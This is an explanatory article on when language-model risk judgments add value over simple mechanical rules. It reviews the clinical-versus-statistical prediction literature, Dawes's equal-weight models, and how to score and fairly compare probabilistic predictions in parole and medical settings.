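# When Language Model Judgments Add Value over Simple Mechanical Decision Rules

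## What counts as a judgment, a mechanical rule and a fair comparison?

Doctors, parole boards, lenders and admissions committees have to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient will live another three months or a prisoner will reoffend after release. An expert can study the case and form an opinion, or someone can put a few facts into a formula. Researchers have compared the two approaches since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually matched or beaten the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled such studies of human health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average.

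Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, are a new way to estimate risk. They can process a written case file and return an estimate in seconds. Whether that estimate is useful depends on what a simple formula would have given for the same case, so the terms of the comparison need to be defined carefully.

### Three ways to estimate the risk of a parolee

In a holistic judgment, a person or a language model weighs the evidence on a case without a fixed formula. Older texts call this "clinical" judgment, even outside clinics. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe an example from the Pennsylvania parole board in 1977 and 1978. An interviewer studied reports from prison staff and a case analyst, met the prisoner, and then rated the risk of future crime and three similar prospects on scales of four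 or five points. The board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, by the board's own definition. Failure is the outcome here, meaning what is predicted and later observed. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above .06 with any outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Carroll and colleagues, who ran that follow-up, also tried an equation with three predictors, which are facts about a case that help predict its outcome. The predictors were the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the last year. The equation reached a correlation of .22, which is weak but better than the interviewers' correlation, although the interviewers had the same three facts. An equation like this is an actuarial model because its weights come from past cases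 with known outcomes.

The federal parole board took a simpler route in 1973, with a score that Hoffman and Beck built from nine items in the prisoner's file (*Parole Decision-Making*, 1974). For example, a prisoner earned a point for having finished school, a point for never having had parole revoked, and up to two points for a clean record of convictions. The maximum was 11. Among 1,581 released prisoners whose files were not used to build the score, 55% of those with 0 to 3 points stayed out of serious trouble for two years, against 91% of those with 9 to 11. The score is close to a unit-weighted rule, which puts the predictors on a common scale, gives each its expected sign and adds them with equal weights. Hoffman and Beck preferred addition to regression because earlier studies had found that it predicted new cases as well as regression did, and because clerks would make fewer mistakes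 with it. *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005) describes a later version with six items and a maximum of 10.

The equation and the point score are both mechanical rules, meaning fixed procedures that always give the same prediction for the same inputs. A board can't use either one to know what a particular prisoner will do. Hoffman and Beck compared their score to a weather report, where a 60% chance of rain means it rained on 60% of similar days.

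### Collecting the evidence and combining it

Someone had to go through the prison files before the points could be added up, but the rule was still mechanical. Dawes and colleagues use "clinical" and "statistical" to describe how a method combines information, whatever its source, so a mechanical rule can take human impressions as inputs. Their best illustration is a 1972 study by Einhorn, in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. They rated each slide on nine features and also gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings did predict survival, modestly. So the pathologists had seen something useful in the slides but lost it when they combined their impressions in their heads.

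The distinction matters for language models, because they can work at either stage, or earlier still, when somebody designs the rule.

A language model judges the whole case when it reads the file and returns the prediction. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to estimate the risk of rearrest. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5, predicted better than a machine learning model they had trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables.

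When a model is used as a reader, it turns text into predictors and ordinary code does the arithmetic. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, had a model mark each finding in emergency notes as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Code then worked out which risk categories were still possible and put a question to the clinician only if the answer could change the category. On 1,200 synthetic cases with a simulated clinician, this method put 99.4% of patients in the right category. When the code treated every unmentioned finding as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients were placed in too low a category. Real notes are messier than synthetic ones, so the difference between the two accuracy figures is probably more informative than either figure alone. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an LLM Pipeline Exceeding Physician-documented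 Cardiovascular Risk Scores*, split the work the same way in a study of past patients at a heart centre.

A language model used as a builder helps to write the rule but does not apply it. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026), a language model proposes yes/no items, and a separate program tests them against patient data and keeps a handful. One resulting checklist, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, has four items, three on lung function and one on days of intravenous antibiotics. Each is worth a point, and two points mean high risk, so a nurse could score it by hand.

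A language model with its randomness switched off gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it technically counts as a mechanical rule. It still belongs with holistic judgment when it judges whole cases, because nobody has fixed which predictors count or by how much. Small changes in the prompt can also change its answers a lot. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, the hospital discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked who would die within 90 days. The model predicted death for 69% of patients with one wording of the question and 36% with another, while 16% actually died.

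### Old cases, new cases and no cases

Labelled cases are past cases whose outcomes are known, and fitting a model requires them. Hoffman and Beck had 902 labelled cases for building their score. A zero-shot prediction uses no labelled cases from the task. Zhan and colleagues made zero-shot predictions by giving the model one patient's summary and a question. When they added five other patients to the prompt, each with the recorded outcome, the prediction was no longer zero-shot.

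A model fitted to a set of cases also fits chance patterns in them, so it will look more accurate on those cases than on others. The federal parole score had a correlation of .318 with outcomes among the 902 prisoners Hoffman and Beck used to build it, and .277 among the 1,581 others. Cross-validation guards against this by testing a model on cases that were not used to fit it. With 100 labelled cases, a researcher can fit the model on 80, test it on the other 20, and repeat with different test groups until every case has been tested once.

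### How to score a probability

Most of the relevant comparisons concern probabilities, which a language model can supply in several ways. Zhan and colleagues used the probability that the model assigned to the answer meaning death. Researchers can also ask the model to state a percentage, or ask it the same yes/no question many times and count the answers. In tests in *TRIAGE* (2026), a paper on predicting risk from hospital measurements, counting beat the stated percentage only with about 30 or more answers per question, which took roughly 30 times as much computation.

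Four invented parolees are enough to show how the scoring works.

| Parolee | Stated risk of rearrest | Rearrested? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 |
| B | 0.4 | yes | 0.36 |
| C | 0.5 | no | 0.25 |
| D | 0.1 | no | 0.01 |

AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. The table has four such pairs (A and C, A and D, B and C, B and D), and only B and C are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

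The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Here it is 0.66 divided by 4, or 0.165. A forecaster who knew only that half of such parolees get rearrested, and said 0.5 each time, would score 0.25. When the outcome occurs in only one case in ten, saying 0.1 each time scores 0.09, so a Brier score means little unless you know how common the outcome is.

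Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a method gives 100 people a 20% risk of rearrest and 20 are later rearrested, it is calibrated for that group. If 40 are rearrested, the observed rate is twice the stated risk.

A method can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated, because AUROC depends only on the order of the cases. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, show this with a formula that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Dividing every probability by 100 would make the formula dangerous without changing its AUROC. The problem was worse for the cancer patients of Zhan and colleagues. With the better wording, the language model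 ranked patients well by risk, with a zero-shot AUROC of 0.858, but its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.227. Using no model and simply giving every patient the death rate for their type of cancer works out at about 0.13. Zhan and colleagues therefore warn against using the model's raw numbers as probabilities before someone has calibrated them on local data.

### Added skill

A baseline is a simple method that a more complex method must outscore to show that it adds value. Added skill is how much more accurate the complex method is than the best simple baseline on the same cases.

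Suppose 100 people leave prison and 40 of them are rearrested within two years. A language model reads each person's full file and predicts correctly for 80 people. A coin flip would be right for about 50, and predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would be right for 60. A simple rule predicts rearrest for anyone with three or more convictions. It flags 40 people, of whom 30 are rearrested, and 10 of the other 60 are rearrested too. The rule is therefore right about 30 of the people it flags and 50 of the people it doesn't, which is also 80 in total. A parole board that already uses this rule would not predict rearrest more accurately by replacing it with the model.

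If the language model and the rule make mistakes on different people, combining them could be more accurate than using either alone. Comparing the rule alone with the rule plus the model would test this.

Added skill can also be negative. In the cancer study, the zero-shot predictions were right for 75.1% of patients at the usual cut-off of 0.5, while predicting survival for everyone was right for 83.6%.

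### Conditions of a fair comparison

Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book started the debate, set two ground rules, which Dawes and colleagues restate: the expert and the formula should get exactly the same data, and chance patterns in the cases used to build the formula should not inflate its accuracy. Four conditions are worth spelling out when the comparison includes a language model.

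Both methods must predict the same cases. The federal point score's correlation of .277 is higher than the Pennsylvania equation's .22, but that doesn't show the point score is better, because the prisoners differed, the follow-up lasted two years in one study and one year in the other, and the two boards defined failure differently.

The judge and the rule should also have the same information, or the study should declare the difference. Dawes and colleagues point out that an unequal contest can be conclusive only when the side with less information wins. The Pennsylvania interviewers knew everything the equation used and more, and the equation still did better, which is conclusive for that board. If the interviewers had won, nobody could say whether they combined the facts better or simply had more of them. GPT-5's win over the administrative model has this problem, because GPT-5 had hearing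 transcripts and the administrative model had 91 variables. The result is useful to a board with unused transcripts, but it does not establish that the language model weighs evidence better than a formula would if somebody first coded the transcripts into predictors. Text can also contain other people's judgments. The discharge summaries in the cancer study state where the patient went next, and of 121 lung cancer patients who went to a hospice, 103 died within 90 days. A formula without a hospice variable would therefore be compared with a language model that could draw on the judgments of the patients' own doctors.

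A fair comparison tests both methods on outcomes that were not used to develop them. Cross-validation ensures this for a formula. For a language model, the outcomes must also be absent from its training text, and the researchers must not use the test results to choose the prompt. Zhan and colleagues fixed their analysis plan before they computed any of the model's scores on the test patients.

The last condition, and the easiest to neglect, is that the baseline must be the best simple rule available. For rearrest, a strong baseline needs very little information. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) used COMPAS, a public dataset of 7,214 criminal cases, and chose a logistic regression (a fitted equation that returns a probability) with only age and the number of prior crimes, because earlier work had shown that such small models do well on these data. A language model that predicts rearrest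 should be compared with that equation. Predicting that no one will be rearrested is a much weaker baseline, which would be right for 53% of the 1,000 test cases.

Zhan and colleagues partly met this condition. They trained logistic regressions on the words in the summaries, with between 264 and 1,733 labelled cases per cancer type. The zero-shot model's lead in AUROC was only 0.014, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Matching the regressions without any labelled cases is still an achievement. But they did not test a formula using age, type of admission and discharge destination, which a hospital could run from its own database, so we don't know whether the language model would have beaten it.

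## What did seventy years of comparing experts with formulas find?

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl asked whether a person or a formula predicts an outcome better from the same facts about a case. He collected the studies that had tried both.

### The studies Meehl counted

The oldest comparison came from the Illinois parole system. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published the outcomes of 3,000 paroles and a simple way to predict them. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of crime and length of sentence, and counted how many of them experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's account of the result. The count's predictions of success were right 76% of the time, slightly less often than those of two prison psychiatrists (85% and 80%). Its predictions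 of failure were right 69% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also call a case doubtful and make no prediction, and Burgess did not report how often they did. The two sides therefore did not predict the same cases, but this probably helped the psychiatrists, who could skip the hard ones.

Sarbin's 1943 study of first-year students at the University of Minnesota had a cleaner design. A clerk entered each student's high school rank and college aptitude score into an equation fitted to an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had both numbers plus several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The counsellors' predictions had a correlation with grades of .69 for the 89 women and .35 for the 73 men, compared with .70 and .45 for the equation. Meehl saw no significant difference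 between the methods in 1954, but Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the gap for men significant. The earlier reading is safer because the study had only 73 men. Either way, the extra tests and interviews did not make the counsellors' predictions more accurate than the equation's.

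In other studies the formula did much better. Wittman (1941) used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatrists' impressions, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier research. Based on the percentages that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the hospital's psychiatrists were right for about 45%. The therapy staff also judged how well the treatment had worked, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score.

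Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later concluded that the exception was also a tie, because its statistics were inflated.

Meehl was more careful about this result than many people who cite it. He knew too little about how skilled the clinicians were, and only five of the studies reported results for each clinician separately. Some researchers had tested an equation on the same cases that set its weights, which made it look more accurate than it was. On the other hand, eight of the 15 studies with several predictors used weights set by judgment or by other crude methods, which makes a formula less accurate. Nearly all the outcomes were success in training or school, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis. Meehl thought Sarbin had been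 premature in declaring a general law in favour of formulas.

### What the meta-analyses found

Grove, Zald and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis on this question in 2000. A meta-analysis converts the results of many studies to one scale so that researchers can compare and average them. This one found an average advantage of about 10% for formulas. The researchers looked for studies in English since the 1920s that predicted human health or behaviour and tested at least one human judge and one mechanical rule. They kept 136 studies, with 617 comparisons.

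Grove and Meehl, who summarised the project before its full publication, say they included only studies in which the judge and the formula made predictions about the same people and the judge had at least all the information the formula had. In most of the studies the judge had more. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists, and the formulas from a cut-off on a single variable to pattern-recognition programs.

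Each study's score was the median gap between its human and mechanical predictions on the common scale. Grove and colleagues counted a gap of at least 0.1 as a clear win, a threshold that Grove and Meehl admit is somewhat arbitrary. For a clear win, a formula must be right about 60% of the time if the judge is right 50% of the time, and about 87% if the judge is right 80% of the time. When accuracy is measured by correlation, a formula at .57 clearly beats a judge at .50.

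By this standard, the formula did better in 63 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. The 1996 summary, which defines the gap slightly differently, reports 64, 8 and 64. So in almost half of the studies, the choice of method made little practical difference.

Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once estimated that deciding a case in a conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But the argument depends on prices. In the 1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician earning $30 an hour could usually interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes. A language model can read a file for very little money, so cost is a weaker reason to prefer the formula when the two tie. Other considerations, such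 as how easily people can check the method, would then matter more.

Results varied widely between studies. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly ahead in 33% to 47% of them and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Grove's team had hoped to find fields where clinicians do better, but the eight studies that clinicians won had no field or profession in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these wins to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. If the two methods were equal, the clear wins should have split about evenly, but formulas won 63 and clinicians won 8.

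Training and experience made little difference to how well clinicians did against the formula. The type of formula mattered somewhat more. Formulas with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well.

Clinicians did worse relative to formulas when they had interview data. An interview adds information, but it may also add vivid details that predict nothing. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues raise the possibility, as a question for further study, that people who assess job candidates give too much weight to personality or manner. A formula avoids this problem crudely, by using only the information people put into it.

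Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, looked only at predictions by mental health practitioners and drew 92 effect sizes from 56 years of research. In their strictest sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the practitioners. That is close to Grove and colleagues' figure, but the two projects probably share many studies, so their results are only partly independent.

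Kuncel and colleagues analysed 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information that went into the formula, and they often had more. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes. Some equations were tested on the same people used to fit them, and Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this in two ways, so the table has two columns for the formula. The first estimate suits an organisation that keeps refining its weights as data come in, while the second, which is stricter, suits one that fits the weights once and reuses them on new applicants.

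| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula, first estimate | Formula, stricter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | .48 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .47 | .46 |

For job performance, Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's gain over experts as more than 50% (.44 against .28). On the stricter estimate the gain is about 43%, which is still large. For advancement and for academic outcomes other than grades, the formula's advantage disappears on the stricter estimate. The correction matters for advancement because the formula's uncorrected average was .50, and one of the equations came from only 35 people.

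Five of the nine job performance samples did not have this problem, because the formula combined the candidates' scores with equal weights. The formula beat the assessors in all five, by .07 to .12. I find these samples the most convincing in the analysis, because the formula had no fitted weights that could make it look better than it was.

The experts beat the formula in only one of the 25 samples, even before the correction. That sample had 38 graduate students, and faculty ratings correlated .74 with their later success, against .54 for the formula.

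### Fields where experts hold their own

Doctors have done better against formulas in medical diagnosis. *Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules versus Clinical Judgment* (2015) is a systematic review of studies that tested doctors and statistical rules on the same patients and checked both against an objective standard. It found that the rules were rarely superior, though it included few studies. Usually one method ruled out the disease in more patients and the other missed fewer cases, because they used different risk thresholds. In those cases, the better method depends on whether a missed diagnosis or an unnecessary treatment does more harm.

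Diagnosis may suit experts better than parole decisions do for a few reasons. Doctors can examine the patient and decide what to look for, and they are identifying a condition that already exists. They also often learn quickly whether they were right. A doctor who suspects a fracture can usually see the X-ray the same day, while a parole board may wait two years for an answer and never learn whether the prisoners it kept in would have reoffended.

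Quick feedback doesn't always help, however. In a 1965 study by Goldberg, judges diagnosed patients from personality test profiles and learned at once whether each diagnosis was correct. After 861 trials, they were still much less accurate than a formula that gave four test scores equal weight. Grove and Meehl conclude that feedback at best brings weaker clinicians up to the level of the better ones, who still don't outperform the formula.

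Later reanalysis has not favored the experts either. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann found that formulas imitating a judge's own past decisions did even better compared with the judges after a correction for measurement error.

### Objections and replies

The psychologist Robert Holt, a long-standing defender of clinical judgment, rightly complained that many of the studies were poor, as the examples from Burgess and Wittman show. But most of the flaws helped the clinicians, who had more information, could sometimes skip doubtful cases and, in Wittman's study, worked alongside the people who judged the results. The main flaw that helped formulas was testing them on the cases used to fit them. When Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this, formulas still did better at predicting job performance, training and grades. Holt's complaint is therefore a good reason to expect formulas to have a smaller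 advantage, and sometimes none, but not to expect experts to do better.

Holt also thought that the studies used weak experts, and some did. In a study by Melton, for example, the 14 counsellors who predicted the grades of 543 new students were still graduate students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three beat it by a margin too small to be significant. Experienced judges have not done much better. At Harvard in 1936, three members of the dean's office and an equation predicted the grades of 100 new students. The equation came second, though all four had similar accuracy. Meehl noted that the best of several judges might have been lucky, and that researchers would have to follow the same judges over time to find out, which few had done. The evidence against the average expert is therefore strong, but there is less evidence on whether a few exceptional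 people can reliably beat a formula.

Holt also complained that the outcomes were short-term. First-term grades are easy to record, but a counsellor may care more about how a student does over several years. Grove and Meehl reply that the studies cover outcomes as different as recovery from cancer, business failure and football results. They invite anyone who thinks experts do better in some field to name it and run the comparison. Their reply addresses the variety of outcomes better than the time they span. Kuncel and colleagues' results give Holt some support, since the formula lost its advantage on advancement and on the group of academic outcomes that included finishing a degree, though the experts still did no better than the formula.

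Many clinicians say that statistics describe groups, while they have to deal with one particular person. Grove and Meehl answer with a story about a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette. The prisoner can choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with five bullets and one with a single bullet. The prisoner will play only once, but would still choose the one with a single bullet.

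Some also object that most clinics have no formula of their own, and that one from elsewhere may not suit their patients. Grove and Meehl point out that clinicians also learned their habits elsewhere. A clinic can test a borrowed formula by having a clerk record its hits and misses over a few hundred cases. If it does badly, the staff can write down the rules they already use and combine them into a new formula.

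### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised an objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then we learn that he broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the formula doesn't account for. There are many kinds of such facts, so together they could affect a lot of people.

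Grove and Meehl reply with an example in which a clinician and a formula make yes/no predictions for 100 people and disagree on 20 of them. Exactly one of the two must be right in each disagreement, so a clinician who is right on 12 of the 20 finishes four correct predictions ahead. Clinicians have rarely finished ahead in the actual studies, so in most studies their departures from the formula can't have been right more often than wrong.

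But clinicians also depart from formulas for worse reasons, such as weighing the same facts inconsistently. Suppose four of the 20 disagreements are real broken legs, and the clinician gets all of them right. The other 16 come from inconsistency, and the clinician gets only five of those right. The formula still wins by 11 to 9. But if the clinician ignored broken legs and changed nothing else, the clinician's score would fall from 9 to 5. Grove and Meehl accept that this could be happening, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had checked.

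They recommend that clinicians override a formula only rarely, and only for facts as clear as a hip cast, which anyone can see and which rules out a trip to the cinema. When a parole officer senses that a prisoner has changed, it is much less certain whether the change is real and how it would affect the prisoner's behavior.

### What the record covers

According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl's result applies only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and people care about accuracy on average. Many predictions about parole, admissions and risk of death meet these conditions. Writing a treatment plan does not, because there are too many possible plans to list and score.

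Most of the rules in these studies used predictors that people had already coded as numbers or categories. Grove and Meehl considered the objection that the important evidence is in words, such as nurses' notes and case histories. They replied that people can code anything in a document, for example by counting every adjective that means "aggressive". They added that any information lost in coding doesn't seem to matter, because clinicians who saw the full record rarely did better than the formulas.

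In these studies, human readers usually gained too little from the extra material to beat a formula. The material could still contain useful information that the readers missed or used badly, as the pathologists did with their own ratings of the biopsy slides. Because all of the judges were human, the studies give us a reason to be sceptical about language models but don't show how much the models would get from the same notes.

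The formulas were also often fitted to past outcomes. Sarbin's and Melton's equations, for example, each came from an earlier group of students. An organisation without labelled cases can't fit an equation like that, but it can choose predictors and weights from expert opinion or earlier research, as Burgess and Wittman did. It can also add up scores with equal weights, as in the five hiring samples. A language model that makes zero-shot predictions should therefore have to beat rules like these, even where nobody has the data to fit a better one.

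## Why do formulas with equal weights predict almost as well as fitted ones?

A unit-weighted rule gives every predictor the same weight, even though some predictors are better than others. Regression, the usual way to fit a formula, chooses the weights that best match past cases. It is often only slightly more accurate than equal weights, and it can be less accurate when there are few past cases to learn from.

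The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are the ones that predict best, as in regression, and "improper" if they are set another way, such as by intuition, at random, or by making them all equal.

### Dawes's five comparisons

Dawes reported five comparisons that he and Corrigan compiled in 1974. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to predict whether each of 861 psychiatric patients would receive a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. In two others, graduate students at Illinois and Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students at Illinois from ten facts, such as test scores, college grades and ratings by peers. The fourth compared how well the admissions committee's original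 ratings and formulas using a test score, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college predicted later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students at Oregon. In the last, a laboratory task, people estimated the values of drawn ellipses, which the experimenters had calculated from size, shape and greyness.

The table gives the correlation of each method's predictions with the outcome.

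| Outcome | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
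| Value of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given | .97 |

The model of the judge is an equation fitted to the judge's own predictions. It usually predicts better than the judge because it is more consistent. The last column shows how well the best weights predict the same cases they were fitted to, so the column before it is the fairer test of regression.

Equal weights beat the average judge in all five comparisons. Only 5 of the 29 psychologists did better than equal weights, and none of the 80 Illinois students who predicted grades did.

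Equal weights predicted new cases better than regression in three of the four comparisons that allow a test, but two of those three, the grade comparisons, used the same 90 students and the same formulas, so they count as one test of the formulas. Regression predicted clearly better for the psychiatric patients (.46 versus .34).

The much-quoted contrast between the admissions committee (.19) and equal weights (.48) rests on even weaker evidence. The committee had changed its rating scale slightly over the years, so Dawes could calculate its correlation from only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.2 to .6. The committee had also admitted all of these students, and leaving out the applicants it rated worst tends to lower its correlation.

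In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) explains that he had believed a model of a judge worked because it captured the judge's expertise. To check, a research assistant built 10,000 formulas for each data set, giving each predictor a weight with the expected sign but a random size. Dawes was surprised that the average random formula predicted better than the models of the judges in three of the five comparisons.

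### The accuracy of an equal-weighted sum

A short formula gives the accuracy of equal weights for standardized predictors. Standardizing a predictor means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (a measure of spread). Without this step, adding a test score of 680 to a grade average of 3.7 would make the grades almost irrelevant.

Suppose there are M standardized predictors. Let v be their average correlation with the outcome, which psychologists call validity, and let c be their average correlation with one another. The sum of the predictors then has this correlation with the outcome:

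M × v ÷ √(M + M(M − 1) × c)

The top of the fraction measures how much the sum moves with the outcome. Each predictor contributes its own validity, so the total is M × v. The bottom is the standard deviation of the sum, which is the square root of its variance. Each predictor contributes 1 to that variance, for a total of M, and its correlations with the M − 1 others add M(M − 1) × c across all predictors.

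For example, suppose three standardized predictors have validities of .4, .3 and .2 and all correlate .2 with one another. The validities add up to .9, and the standard deviation of the predictors' sum is the square root of 3 + 6 × .2, or about 2.05. Dividing .9 by 2.05 gives a correlation of about .44 between the sum and the outcome, which is higher than the best single predictor's .4.

The best possible weights for these predictors are about .34, .21 and .09, and they give a correlation of about .47. The largest weight is nearly four times the smallest, but weighting all three predictors equally lowers the correlation by only .03.

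Overlap between predictors also affects accuracy. The equal-weighted sum would reach .52 if the three were uncorrelated, but only .32 if they correlated .8 with one another, because the second and third would mostly repeat the first.

Dawes used the formula to explain why equal weights predict better than random positive weights do on average. The average of many formulas with random positive weights is the equal-weighted sum, because the differences in their weights cancel out. A sum of scores that each correlate positively with the outcome predicts better than those scores do on average, so the equal-weighted sum must predict better than the typical random formula.

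### The cost of estimating weights

The figure of .47 applies when the best weights are known, but a researcher has to estimate them from a limited number of cases.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variance in the outcome that a formula explains. In the example, the best weights explain 21.8% and equal weights explain 19.3%, a difference of 2.5 points. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect a correlation, so with three predictors regression has to estimate two quantities. Estimating each one reduces the share of variance explained on new cases by about the unexplained share divided by n, the number of cases in the sample. The total loss is therefore about 2 × .78 ÷ n, which equals 2.5 points when n is about 62.

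So with about 60 labelled cases, or 20 per predictor, regression and equal weights would be about equally accurate. Regression would reach a correlation on new cases of about .41 if fitted to 30 cases and .46 if fitted to 300. The equal-weighted sum stays at .44 regardless of sample size because it has no weights to estimate.

Dawes's rule of thumb, based on computer simulations by several researchers, is that regression needs 15 to 20 cases per predictor before it does better than equal weights. He says the number depends on how strong the predictors are and how they overlap. It can be much lower. If the three validities were .5, .2 and .1, equal weights would reach a validity of .39 and the best weights .51, and regression would do better than equal weights after only 10 to 15 cases in total. Equal weights do best when the predictors are about equally good, and an organisation can't check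 that without labelled cases.

Dawes's data mostly fit this account. In the Illinois data, which had nine students per predictor, the regression's correlation fell from .69 on the students used to fit it to .57 on new ones. In the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per predictor, the correlation did not fall. The faculty ratings are harder to explain. Dawes fitted the weights on half of the 111 students, about 18 per predictor, and the correlation fell from .54 to .38. Estimating three weights should cause a much smaller drop, so an unlucky split of a small sample probably accounts for part of it, and this comparison likely exaggerates the advantage of equal weights.

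Statisticians would call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are biased, because they are nearly always wrong, but they don't vary from sample to sample. Fitted weights are right on average but vary a lot when data are scarce. *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a post on the statistics blog Minimally Sufficient, describes simple weights as extreme regularizers, where regularization means deliberately keeping a formula's weights from fitting the data too closely. Its one criticism of the paper it discusses is that the paper faults regression in general without mentioning this ordinary trade-off.

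Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, adds that a few extreme cases can pull fitted weights far from their true values. These cases usually don't recur in the same form in new data, so the fitted formula predicts less accurately there. Equal weights also avoid this problem.

Sometimes there is no outcome data to fit a formula to. Dawes's example is a graduate school that wants to predict how fulfilled its applicants will be in their careers. The school has no agreed measure of this and would have to wait 20 years for data. It can still standardize the test scores, grades and letters of recommendation and add them up.

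### Why the signs matter more than the weights

Different weights often produce nearly the same predictions. Dawes points out that if X and Y are unrelated standardized predictors, scores from X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate .80, even though the first formula gives Y twice the weight of X and the second does the opposite. If X and Y correlated .5 with each other, the two sets of scores would correlate .93.

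Dawes calls this a "flat maximum". A plot of a formula's accuracy against its weights is nearly flat around its peak, so small changes from the best weights barely reduce accuracy. Wainer shows why. For a single standardized predictor, the loss in explained variance is the square of the error in the weight, so an error of .1 loses 1% of the variance and an error of .3 loses 9%.

Wainer stated this as a theorem for uncorrelated predictors whose true weights are spread evenly between .25 and .75. Giving every predictor a weight of .5 lowers the share of variance explained by an average of 1/48 per predictor. (The paper prints 1/96 because of an arithmetic error.) With three predictors, the best weights explain roughly 81% of the variance, and equal weights explain about 6 percentage points less.

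This loss is small, but few real problems have predictors that strong. Wainer notes that the loss is the same for any range of weights that is .5 wide. If the true weights lay between 0 and .5, the best weights for three predictors would explain only about 25% of the variance, and equal weights would still lose 6 points, about a quarter of what the best weights explain. Wainer's conclusion that unequal weights are rarely worth using for prediction is therefore too strong.

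Giving a predictor the wrong sign can reduce accuracy much more than giving it a poorly chosen weight. In the example with validities of .4, .3 and .2, weights of 3, 2 and 1 produce a correlation of .47, the same as the best weights to two decimal places. Weights of 1, 2 and 3, which reverse the order, still produce .37. But with equal weights, giving the strongest predictor the wrong sign lowers the correlation from .44 to .06.

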